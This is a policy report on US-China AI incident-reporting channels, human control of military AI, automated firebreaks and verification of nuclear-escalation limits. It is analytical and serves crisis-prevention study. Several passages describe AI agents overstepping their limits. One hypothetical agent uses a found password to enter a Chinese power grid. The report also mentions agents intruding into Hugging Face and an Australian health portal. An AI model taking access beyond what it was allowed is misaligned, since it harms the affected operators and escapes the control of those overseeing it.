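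Contacts between the American and Chinese armed forces have improved. Talks on safety at sea stopped in August 2022, resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting on 2 and 3 November 2026. These meetings took place in a friendly period, so they don't show that anyone would answer a call during a standoff over Taiwan.

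### The channel agreed in September 2026

The American and Chinese governments each describe the AI channel in a few sentences. The White House wrote that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). SI stands for super intelligence, Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version of the sentence uses "AI" instead of "SI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

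The difference in terms could help a government avoid reporting an accident. According to a copy of the White House fact sheet in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the leaders adopted "super intelligence" as the term for "the applicable emerging technologies", without listing those technologies. A government could therefore argue that the software involved was too simple to count.

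The armed forces have a separate process. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither government has explained how the memorandum would connect to the AI channel, although an incident involving a military AI system would fall under both.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He didn't say whether it was working (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI but no breakthrough (The Straits Times,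 *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The White House had not published its own account by the next day (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). By early December there was no public sign that anyone could use the channel.

Neither side has announced who would answer. Lonergan recounts that American officials proposed the arrangement when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Both men mainly handle economic policy, and neither commands the forces or intelligence agencies that would know about an intrusion. VOA quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutions.

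It is just as unclear what each side would have to share. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the September summit Trump told reporters he was "not looking to open it up" because the United States was ahead. A useful message about a runaway agent would reveal something about how the agent works. Triolo thinks the channel could survive a period of high tension, depending on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

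### What should trigger a call?

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to act as triggers. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the threshold to be higher, at serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson says any incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

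Suppose, for illustration, that American and Chinese AI agents stray into the other country's systems 1,000 times a year, and ten of these cases involve something important, such as a hospital or a power grid. If the rule covers all unauthorised access, the desks handle about three messages a day, of which one in 100 matters, and tired staff may skim the important one. If the rule requires serious harm, there may be only one or two messages a year, but they will arrive after the harm has happened.

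A third option is to base the rule on where the agent went, which the company can usually establish long before anyone knows the damage. Ten messages a year would be manageable, and each would deserve attention. However, governments would have to say which networks they consider vital, which would tell a rival where to aim. India and Pakistan do something similar under an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. But those are mostly large sites that satellites can see, unlike secret military networks. Governments could instead name broad categories, such as electricity and hospitals, and leave out the networks that carry nuclear orders. That would omit the most dangerous case unless Sisson's rule covered it separately.

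Sisson also distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. An attacker won't report its own attack, so in those cases the channel is useful only if the victim can ask the other side whether it was responsible. The 1971 agreement allowed for such questions as well as notifications.

### An agent in a foreign power grid

In one hypothetical case, a Californian company has an AI agent collecting data on electricity prices during a tense week around Taiwan. The agent finds a password online and uses it to enter the network of a Chinese grid operator, and from then on even a few hours' delay in responding matters.

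| Hour | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody notices | Nobody notices |
| 3 | Nobody notices | The operator finds an unknown account on a computer that controls substations, and disables it |
| 4 | Nobody notices | The operator alerts the authorities |
| 6 | The company's monitoring software flags odd traffic, and an engineer stops the agent | Investigators trace the connection to rented American servers |
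| 9 | The company identifies the network as a Chinese grid, and its lawyers discuss whom to tell | Officials brief leaders on an American intrusion |
| 11 | The company calls federal cyber officials | Leaders discuss a response |
| 16 | Officials send Beijing a first message | The incident desk compares it with the operator's records |
| 24 | Officials send the agent's logs | Investigators check whether the agent left anything behind |

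China learns first here, because the operator is watching its own network and Chinese rules require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident within an hour. If the operator had missed the intruder, the company would have known first and could have kept quiet.

The company may have no duty to tell anyone in Washington. Triolo points out that both governments would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. California has had such a rule since January 2026, but it counts loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. A break-in abroad that hurt no one probably wouldn't qualify. Any report would go to the state's emergency office, which has no channel to Beijing. The company might call federal officials anyway, to get help and look responsible, but its lawyers might want to wait, since it may have broken the law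 in two countries.

Officials need the five hours between the company's call and the first message to check that "this wasn't us" is true, because a false denial could ruin the channel for years. American spies may have their own access to the same grid, and the agencies that would know share such secrets with very few people.

Washington could send a shorter message at hour 11, reporting that an American company's agent may have entered a Chinese power network, that the company has stopped the agent, and that more information will follow by a stated time. Washington would then be admitting a possible intrusion without claiming to know the whole story. The 1971 agreement took the same approach by requiring a call about unexplained events.

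Beijing could also speed things up by asking at hour 6, but its investigators might hesitate because a question would warn a real attacker that they had found the intrusion.

The later message should give the times, internet addresses and accounts involved, what the company had asked the agent to do, what the agent is known to have done, how to remove anything it left behind, and someone to phone. Even this slow timetable is optimistic, since OpenAI took ten days to identify itself publicly after the Hugging Face intrusion and nearly three months to tell Australia about the health portal.

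### Would Beijing believe it?

Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 25 per cent chance that the intrusion was deliberate preparation for an attack. An apology alone wouldn't change that estimate, because an attacker would send one too.

Now suppose the message reveals the stolen password, the hidden accounts and the method of entry. An honest government might send it nine times out of ten, but an attacker might do so only one time in ten, because it would lose its access. The message would then lower the estimated chance of a deliberate attack from 25 per cent to about 4 per cent.

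With the same numbers, the chance rises to 75 per cent if no message comes, because Beijing expected an innocent government to call. But in the timetable above, Beijing hears nothing for 16 hours only because the right people in Washington don't yet know. Slow reporting is therefore more dangerous with a channel that both sides trust than with no channel. The agreement could reduce this effect by setting a normal time for a first message, such as 24 hours, so that officials don't treat silence before then as evidence of guilt.

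Beijing would have other reasons for doubt. It has accused American spies of breaking into its national time centre, the company may well have Pentagon contracts, and an attacker with a second way into the grid could give up the first without losing access. Logs are also easy to forge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this problem with nuclear treaties, which inspectors could check by physical measurement. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. AI has no equivalent test. Still, the Chinese operator has its own records, and details that match in both sets would be hard to fake.

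### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who talks | Where it would help most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' line | Presidents | An intrusion into nuclear command networks | Leaders know little about the software, and each call is a political event |
| Military line | Defence officials and commanders | A drone or ship that fires by mistake | China has cut it off when angry |
| Technical desk | Duty officers and engineers | The power grid case | It can't speak for the armed forces |
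| Agreement on autonomous incidents | Nobody, at the time | Encounters between uncrewed ships or aircraft | Hard to check, and open to exploitation |
| CATALINK | Leaders of several states | A crisis in which ordinary lines have failed | It doesn't make anyone answer |

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a good precedent for the technical desk. Washington and Moscow agreed to open them in 1987. The centres are staffed day and night and have exchanged thousands of routine notices about missile tests and inspections. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use them for cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The centre delivered the message, but this didn't settle the dispute because Russia denied involvement.

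Regular use of a channel means that staff know each other and the equipment works when something serious happens. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Steve Kelly, Sylvia Mishra and Catherine Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology call for Washington and Beijing to develop this kind of "habit of talking". A desk that passed on minor, routine incidents every month would probably do more for that habit than a leaders' line that sat unused for years.

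An agreement on autonomous incidents would adapt the 1972 rules to machines. The US National Security Commission on AI suggested one, and CNAS developed the idea. Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, has also praised the 1972 agreement as a model. Adapting the rules isn't simple, because an uncrewed boat follows its program and can't bend a rule about distance, as a captain can, when a storm or a fishing boat gets in the way. A rival that knew the boat would always turn away at 500 metres could herd it wherever the rival liked. A navy also can't easily confirm that a rival's software contains the agreed rules, though it could watch how the rival's boats behave over hundreds of encounters.

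CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, aims to give leaders a global communications system that would survive cyberattacks, jamming or even nuclear explosions. Messages would travel over several independent networks between simple devices, with openly published designs that each government could inspect for hidden access. Unlike most hotlines, it would connect many countries, including nuclear-armed rivals with no good line between them. It would matter most in the case where an intruder has damaged a command network and neither side trusts its ordinary equipment, but would add little in the power grid case, where the phones work and leaders still have to find out what to say.

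These designs cover different situations, so any one alone would leave gaps. If the two governments are willing to create only one new institution, the technical desk looks like the best start, provided its staff can reach the military line and the leaders within minutes.

### The case for modest measures, and its limits

Lonergan judges the new channel as confidence-building rather than arms control, because it doesn't slow either country's AI development, change the balance of power, or include any means of verification or enforcement. Its narrower aim is to make inadvertent and accidental escalation less likely. Two governments can share that aim even if each wants to win the AI race. China acknowledged the danger of miscalculation in a 2021 official paper on military AI. McGuire, who is sceptical of deeper cooperation, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the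 most the relationship allows.

Lonergan also thinks differing views of AI could complicate the channel. China's leaders regard AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international stability, so they might want to report, or complain about, an American chatbot that spreads political criticism in Chinese. American officials would consider that free speech, and arguments over it could tie up a line meant for accidents.

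Deception is a harder problem. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter used the hotline to demand their withdrawal. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them, though Soviet forces had just killed its president. A government preparing an attack could also lie through an AI incident channel, blaming a malfunction to gain a few hours. The best protection is to look for detail that is damaging to disclose, as described above, and to refuse to lower defences because of a message alone. A government caught lying will not be believed next time, but one that expects to win a war soon may not care.

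No hotline, however well designed, can keep up with automated systems. They could exchange dozens of blows before a person understood the first, and a call between capitals takes far longer. Even in the power grid case, where nobody shoots, one message took 16 hours. In a fast exchange, a hotline is useful only once the firing has paused, when leaders can agree not to resume. Rules like those of 1972 work sooner because software can follow them without waiting for a call, but the two sides would have to agree on them and build them into their systems before the crisis.

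## What limits on AI systems could keep a crisis from getting out of hand?

Besides rules for encounters at sea, diplomats and researchers have proposed four main kinds of limit on AI systems and nuclear forces.

| Limit | What it would block | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only a person may decide to use nuclear weapons | A machine launching on a false alarm | A leader launching on the same false alarm |
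| No AI system may attack nuclear command networks or vital infrastructure on its own | An agent cutting a nuclear link or a power supply without orders | Spying, and attacks that a person orders |
| Automatic pauses | An exchange of fire growing before anyone can step in | One early strike on something vital |
| Slower nuclear postures | A leader launching within minutes on a mistaken warning | Fear of losing the weapons or the leadership to a first strike |

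A country's nuclear posture is how it deploys its nuclear weapons and plans to use them. A country can give its leaders more time by adopting a slower posture, for example by dropping plans to launch before incoming warheads land.

### What governments have promised

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain have issued similar statements, according to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025). The promise covers only the decision itself, not the software that informs the person making it. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says governments have disavowed nuclear launches decided by machines but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

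Donald Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the two sides' accounts differ. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, which is a statement about what they should do with AI in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

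Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. If humans must be involved in "any" military decision, a warship's automatic defences would arguably need approval for every shot, but they probably wouldn't if the rule covers only "major" actions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide what counts as major. That is hard to do in advance because an action's importance often depends on how the other side takes it. For example, switching on a ship's defences looks like a tactical decision, but China could treat it as a major one if they killed Chinese fishermen.

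Broader agreements have lost the support of the strongest military powers. China endorsed the declaration of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and the United States signed the second summit's document in 2024, along with more than 60 other countries. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed. The United States, China, Russia and Israel refused, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Hiebert wants middle powers to keep developing the rules until the military powers see their value. That might work eventually, but it would do little to help in a crisis over Taiwan in the next few years.

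At the United Nations, large majorities have voted for limits on AI that the main military powers oppose. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against the resolution, although the three Western powers had already endorsed human control of nuclear use. They may have opposed it partly because it covered whole command systems, not just the launch decision.

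American policy has also shifted. In 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted in committee against a resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, the United States voted against its successor.

Separate talks in Geneva deal with autonomous weapons. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining them (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). In October 163 states at the General Assembly called for negotiations on rules, with the United States and Russia among five opponents (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). But the November conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer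 robots*, 2026). The experts who draft it can still recommend a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

Even a strong treaty from the Geneva talks would probably leave out much of what could worsen a nuclear crisis. Bruun and colleagues explain that the talks focus mainly on the laws of war and on autonomous weapons. Software that recommends targets to a person or interprets warning data would not count as an autonomous weapon.

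### What counts as human control?

Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang made more specific proposals in September 2026. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure, The Straits Times reports. Jiang proposes red lines against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems, as well as protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

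Sisson's rule would still let a person order an attack on a nuclear network. That makes the rule easier to accept, because a state would give up only the possibility of attacking by mistake. But the rule might not cover the most likely accident. In the hypothetical case of a Chinese agent in an American communications network, the unit running the agent had told it to avoid nuclear systems, but nothing marked the network as nuclear. Nobody started an attack, so Beijing could claim to have kept the rule even though a nuclear link was down.

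A stricter rule would require a person to approve each new military network an agent enters and any change it makes there. Intelligence agencies would resist this because it would slow their work. Governments would also need rules for companies, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian health portal were OpenAI's.

Jiang's other main proposal is a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Suppose both navies promise meaningful human control over attacks on ships. In one navy, an officer approves every shot, while in the other, an officer switches on a system for six hours and sets rules for what it may attack. Officers in the second navy might think they were keeping the promise, while those in the first would accuse them of cheating.

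Diplomats in Geneva have argued for years over whether the laws of war require meaningful human control of weapons or whether the human involvement needed depends on the situation. According to Bruun and colleagues, most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" in 2025, but the United States considers it useful guidance, not an existing legal requirement. India and Israel questioned whether it would apply when a state designs a weapon as well as when it uses one. China told the Geneva talks in 2022 that the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable have several features, one being that nobody can stop them once they have started. By that standard, a weapon with a working off switch might be acceptable no matter how little people supervised it.

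Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is one of a pair in which American and Chinese experts each wrote their own definitions, so that the other side would know exactly what they meant. This seems a better first step than agreeing on a single phrase, which could hide a disagreement until a crisis exposed it.

Companies have tried to set limits too. Hiebert recounts that Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or, at least until they were reliable enough, for fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and quickly made a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI's national security chief argued that its models couldn't be part of a weapon because they would run only on remote servers. But officers could still use the models for intelligence analysis or planning, where a model would be most likely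 to mislead a leader. A company's limits also bind a government only while that government remains a customer.

### One target every 86 seconds

Most of these promises depend on a person being able to say no. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, argued that an approval button alone doesn't demonstrate control. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Witnesses at the hearing also worried about software that recommends targets and leaves a person formally responsible.

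The 2026 campaign against Iran is the largest known case. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken much longer. Fifty teams working at the same time would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners also chose targets before the war, and 20 teams working ten hours a day for 30 days could have spent six hours on each of 1,000 targets.

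The public doesn't know how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took, so the figure isn't evidence of whether the review was careful. Once prepared lists run out, spending just 30 minutes on each of 1,000 new targets a day would take 500 hours of work daily, or more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. An armed force that wanted to keep up that pace with fewer people would have to review less carefully.

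### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American strikes hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* describes preliminary findings, reported in March, that American forces hit the school with a Tomahawk missile because of outdated targeting information. The school was built almost a decade ago on land that a Revolutionary Guard naval unit had used, and American records still classified it as a military site.

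AI's role is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Officials told Bloomberg that the school was entered into Maven under its old classification and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day, according to NDTV's *Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped*. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, told NDTV he believed a human made the decision with AI's help. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reports.

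These accounts are compatible, since the software could have worked as designed on a wrong record and a person who trusted the result too much could have approved it. Press reports cited by Hiebert describe American forces using Anthropic's Claude inside Maven during the campaign. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

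If Bloomberg's account is right, the planners probably had much longer than 86 seconds, because they were working on the target list before the war. But more time helps little when reviewers rely on the same records as the software. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong, and 15 of those errors come from old records that the reviewers also trust. Even if the reviewers catch the other five errors, they will still approve 15 wrong targets. Recent photographs of the sites would help them far more than another hour with the old records.

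The strike could not cause a nuclear crisis with Iran, but a similar error in a war with China might lead to an attack on a missile base that American records still list as conventional after nuclear missiles have moved in. Human approval would offer little protection if the approving officer saw only the old label.

The Pentagon has also weakened some of the work meant to prevent such mistakes. Its inspector general reported in May that the programme to reduce civilian harm had lost staff, that funding for its data platform had ended and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting, according to Military Times.

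### Making approval mean something

Human approval can fail as a safeguard even when the approving officer is careful. In the session of the Hoover game that Joshua Keating played, the AI system malfunctioned and killed Americans even though the players had required a human order before it fired. A person who approves a goal for an AI agent may also never see the hundreds of steps the agent takes to reach it. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* examines how to keep agents' actions in line with human intent when an adversary is interfering with them.

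Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers at the September hearing to consider how a system fails in the conditions where it will operate, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Armed forces could also test the reviewers. Airport scanners regularly add images of fake weapons to ordinary bags, which shows supervisors which staff are paying attention. A military command could add a few known errors to its target lists and count how many the reviewers catch, with a second check to make sure nobody fires at those targets. If reviewers miss most of them, their approval adds little protection, whatever the rules require.

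### Pauses built into the software

Kimball considers keeping a human in the loop necessary but not enough. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", safeguards in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

The hard part is choosing what should trigger a pause. Suppose a system has to stop when its responses reach three times the size of the first attack. In the response loop where each response is 1.2 times the last, it would stop after about 14 seconds. If each response only matched the last, the system would never stop. A cap on the total number of shots would solve this, but neither rule would prevent the first shot from hitting an early-warning radar. To prevent that, the software would need a list of places it must never attack without a person's order.

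If a ship's automated defences paused after 20 shots, an enemy could send 21 cheap drones. It would be safer to let the system shoot down incoming missiles and drones without limit, but require a person's order before it fires at the ship or base that launched them. Shooting down a missile rarely kills anyone, so the other side has less reason to retaliate. A navy could adopt this rule by itself, without trusting its rival or revealing any code. The navy would still need a way to recognise crewed aircraft, which American Patriot crews failed to do in 2003.

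The same distinction would work in cyber operations. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. If the software could disconnect an intruder on its own but needed a person's approval to break into the intruder's network, its automatic response would be much harder to mistake for an attack. But the defender might lose the chance to stop an attack at its source while waiting for that approval.

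### Slower nuclear postures

A false warning is much less dangerous if leaders don't have to act on it. Kimball urges nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

In the earlier calculation, 91 per cent of alarms in a crisis signalled a real attack. Even then, a leader who launched on every alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake nine times in 100. Waiting for confirmed explosions would avoid those mistakes. An agreement on sole purpose would reduce a different danger by ruling out a nuclear response to a cyberattack on a command network or the loss of a warning satellite.

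The main military objection is that waiting could mean losing missiles in fixed silos. The United States could accept that loss more easily than China because it has more submarines at sea, as long as those submarines stay hidden. Allies such as Japan and Poland might object to a sole-purpose declaration, since they may want the American nuclear threat to deter conventional attacks too.

How a country slows down its nuclear forces also matters. Storing warheads away from missiles makes a sudden launch impossible, but in a crisis each side might rush to put them back, and the other could mistake this for preparation for an attack. A country that leaves its missiles ready but removes launch on warning from its plans avoids that race, but its rival can't see the change.

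Governments are moving in the other direction. Perry World House notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Emmanuel Macron plans to enlarge France's arsenal, and Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, wants limited nuclear options that the United States could rationally use. Still, any government can give itself more time without a treaty.

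### How could a rival know?

Whether a weapon needs a person's approval to fire may depend on a software setting that a crew could change after the inspectors leave. Inspectors who could read the code might also learn how to defeat the weapon. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a general problem, which is that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may reveal enough to make the inspected country less secure.

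Checking records of decisions may be easier than checking code. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a secret record of each attack, showing who was responsible and what information they had. The state would also deposit a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. After a disputed attack, the state could hand over that one record, and others could check it against the fingerprint. After an accidental sinking, this would help a government that needs to prove no one ordered the shot. But a dishonest state could create a false record from the start, and an honest record might show only that an officer had clicked "approve".

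Perry World House suggests that civilian AI could make agreements easier to reach, because commercial standards and testing practices are already partly public and governments could refer to them without exposing classified programmes. The United States and China might agree that any AI system handling nuclear warning data must pass a named public test, though each would still have to trust the other's report of the results. Perry World House also suggests that agreements could keep up with changes in AI, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology.

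Kimball wants military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Domestic auditors could see secrets that no foreign inspector would. An American audit might even persuade some people in Beijing, since Congress and the press sometimes expose what the Pentagon wants to hide, but Washington would have little reason to trust a Chinese or Russian audit.

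### Should states agree to limits they can't check?

Arms limits without inspections have a mixed record. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons from abroad and from ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service without inspections, although American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after joining.

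The difference probably lies in what each side wanted. Gorbachev had good reasons to gather scattered nuclear weapons while his country was falling apart, while Soviet leaders in the 1970s believed that secret germ weapons would give them an advantage. A limit that nobody verifies is therefore most likely to hold when a state has little to gain by cheating.

Human control of nuclear launch passes this test for most leaders, who want to keep that power anyway. It may fail for a leader who expects a strike to kill the whole government. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in case of such a strike. Sisson's rule passes too, since a state that wants to attack a rival's nuclear network can still have a person order it. Limits on the speed of conventional fighting are much less likely to hold, because a side could win battles by secretly ignoring them. Trump has warned that broad restraints on AI could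 give China an advantage, and that argument is strongest against these speed limits.

Promises that no one verifies can also change behaviour inside a government. If a president has publicly promised human control, engineers can write it into the requirements for new software, and officers can object to a system that lacks it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. But a vague promise may do harm if leaders treat the matter as settled. And without verification, a government falsely accused of cheating has no way to prove it complied.

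A trusted promise would also make any remaining accident look more suspicious. In the example of the damaged American nuclear network, officers thought a mishap three times as likely as an attack, which put the chance of an attack at 25 per cent. If Sisson's rule prevented two-thirds of mishaps and no deliberate attacks, the two would become equally likely, and the chance that the next broken link was an attack would be 50 per cent. The rule would still reduce the danger overall unless it made leaders more than three times as likely to retaliate after each mishap. Governments could guard against that by agreeing in advance that software will sometimes break the rule, and that the first response to an apparent breach should be to ask the other side about it.

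## Which formats help experts think through escalation scenarios?

A government can forbid its software to attack certain places without a person's order, but only if someone has thought of those places beforehand. Designers can overlook important cases, as when those who built the Soviet warning satellites did not allow for sunlight on clouds. Experts can look for such gaps before a crisis in formats ranging from a discussion around a table to a wargame with 100 teams. Much of the best evidence about these formats comes from psychology experiments and business, so it is important to distinguish the findings that concern conflict.

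### Writing before talking

Many meetings start with open brainstorming. Alex Osborn, the American advertising executive who popularised it, told groups to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, build on each other's suggestions and criticise nothing. He claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

Researchers soon found the opposite. In 1958 a team pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone, removed the duplicates, and counted nearly twice as many as four people produced by talking together. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. People working alone did better in 18 of them. The other four, which all used pairs, showed no difference.

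Diehl and Stroebe then ran their own experiments. In one, 48 German schoolboys spent 15 minutes thinking of ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. When the boys expected to be assessed individually, four working alone produced an average of 84 different ideas between them, while four talking together produced 32. The boys working alone also had more good ideas, 13 compared with the groups' three.

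The main cause was waiting to speak. Diehl and Stroebe put students in separate rooms, with lights that showed when another member of their foursome was talking. Foursomes whose members had to stay silent while someone else spoke produced 38 ideas if they could hear each other and 46 if they couldn't. Foursomes who could ignore the lights produced 103. Ordinary groups had time to spare, since talk filled only 73 per cent of the session. Diehl and Stroebe suspect that waiting stopped people from developing new thoughts.

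Each condition had only three groups of four, but Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, found the same pattern when they combined earlier studies. The productivity loss was greater in larger groups and smaller when people wrote their ideas down instead of saying them aloud.

Fear of judgement also reduces the number of ideas people produce. Students working alone on how to increase economic growth, an unpopular aim among their friends, had 46 ideas when they expected no evaluation and 24 when they expected other students to watch a recording. Diehl and Stroebe consider this a minor reason why groups do badly. It may matter more when officials from rival countries meet, because an officer who suggests that their own country's warning system could fail might face consequences later. Diehl and Stroebe also recount an older experiment in which groups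 produced least when members believed all the others were experts.

The nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, avoids most of the waiting. Everybody writes down ideas silently for about ten minutes. Each person then reads out one idea at a time, and a facilitator lists them all without debate. The group discusses the list only to clarify it, and then members privately rank their favourites. This produces a long list with a score beside each idea.

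The scores are the weak part because ranking favours ideas many people already hold, while the most useful contribution to a discussion of escalation may be an odd failure that only one engineer has noticed. Organisers can keep the whole list and mark any idea that one person feels strongly about.

None of these experiments was about conflict. It is unclear whether the extra ideas would be as valuable in strategy as their number suggests, but generals would probably also lose ideas while waiting to speak.

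### Starting from the disaster

In a premortem, a method devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the leader asks the group to imagine that a plan has failed disastrously. Everybody writes down why, then they read out their reasons in turn. Criticising a plan can look disloyal, but here everyone is asked to do it, so the reasons often include worries that people had kept to themselves.

The evidence for premortems is weaker than their reputation suggests. Klein has written that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the correct reasons for future outcomes. But the 1989 study behind this figure, by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, measured the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether they were correct. In a 2010 study, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic.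 A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other kinds of criticism did. That is useful if planners are overconfident, but it doesn't show that people found the right faults. A premortem also doesn't indicate how likely the disaster is.

Scenario grids come from corporate planning. A group lists the forces that could shape the future, picks two that are important and uncertain, and crosses them to make four futures. For a false warning, one axis might be whether leaders have minutes or hours to respond, and the other whether they have an independent sensor to check. The group then tests each remedy in all four futures.

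| | Leaders have hours | Leaders have minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent sensor** | The sensor or a phone call can expose the mistake | Only the sensor works fast enough |
| **No independent sensor** | A phone call may work | Neither helps, so only a slower nuclear posture does |

A grid like this can show that a popular remedy fails in half the scenarios. But it covers only two uncertainties, and these may be linked. A country with little time to decide may also have few sensors, which would make the worst scenario more likely than the others.

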